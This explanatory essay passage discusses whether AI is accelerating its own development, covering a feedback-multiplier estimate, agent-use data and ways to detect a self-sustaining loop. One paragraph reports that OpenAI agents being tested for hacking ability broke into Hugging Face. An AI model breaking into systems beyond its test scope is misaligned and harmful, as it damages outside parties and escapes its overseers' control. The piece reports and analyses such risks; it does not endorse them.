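OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every main idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that one researcher said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from a few people, but they concern coming up with ideas, the part of research that agents had seemed least able to do.

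In the model of self-improvement as a nuclear pile, feedback of strength *k* multiplies what people achieve by 1/(1 − *k*). Suppose that Anthropic's pace doubled and that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, as METR tentatively estimated. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which makes *k* about 0.4. If AI was already helping before October 2025, *k* would be somewhat higher. Feedback of that strength matters a great deal, but it is well below 1, the level at which it would sustain itself. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but was not confident of this.

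### Effects outside the tests

More use of AI has not brought a matching rise in results. At OpenAI, agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October 2026, while the index showed the pace of progress increasing only slightly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that AI's effects can be harder to see in data from real-world use than in simulated tests. So far this looks more like the slow spread of the electric motor than like a nuclear explosion.

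Effects on security have come more abruptly. In July 2026 OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's safety work, already growing, grew much faster after the attack. In early December the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid switch to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. In *AI #197*, thezvi treats this as a warning about what AI can do, but the details were still unclear when he wrote. A defence fails once an attacker is good enough to beat it, so steady progress in hacking can have sudden results.

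Paul Christiano, who in 2018 argued for a slow takeoff and now sits on OpenAI's board, is not reassured by gradual progress. Speaking for himself in November 2026, he said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlying view, even among people who worry about such risks.

### How to tell a steep trend from a threshold

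If AI has improved steadily because companies keep spending more on chips and staff, progress should slow when their spending levels off. If feedback has become self-sustaining, progress should keep accelerating even then. Nobody can test this while spending rises every year. Franco and colleagues do not think benchmark curves can settle whether the recent acceleration reflects a different kind of progress or just more spending.

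Laboratories could measure the feedback more directly by withholding their newest agents from randomly chosen teams for a few months and comparing results. OpenAI has only asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These answers show that the researchers value the agents, but not how much the agents speed up improvements to the models.

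Measuring the speed-up repeatedly would give some warning. Speed-ups of 2, 4 and then 10 in successive six-month periods would suggest that *k* in the pile model was approaching 1, while a speed-up that stayed near 2 would suggest a strong but limited loop.

If one company's loop became self-sustaining first, its lead should widen and no rival should overtake it. Outsiders might miss this, because companies can use their best models privately for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's study covered three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. A comparison of companies would therefore have to include their internal models.

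A leap on another pass-or-fail benchmark would be much weaker evidence, since a steady fall in the rate of mistakes could produce it. A sudden break in a finer measure would be harder to explain that way. One candidate is perplexity, which OpenAI has published for its base models. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text before any further training. If perplexity fell far below its trend without a matching rise in computing power or data, the most likely explanation would be a large improvement in the method.
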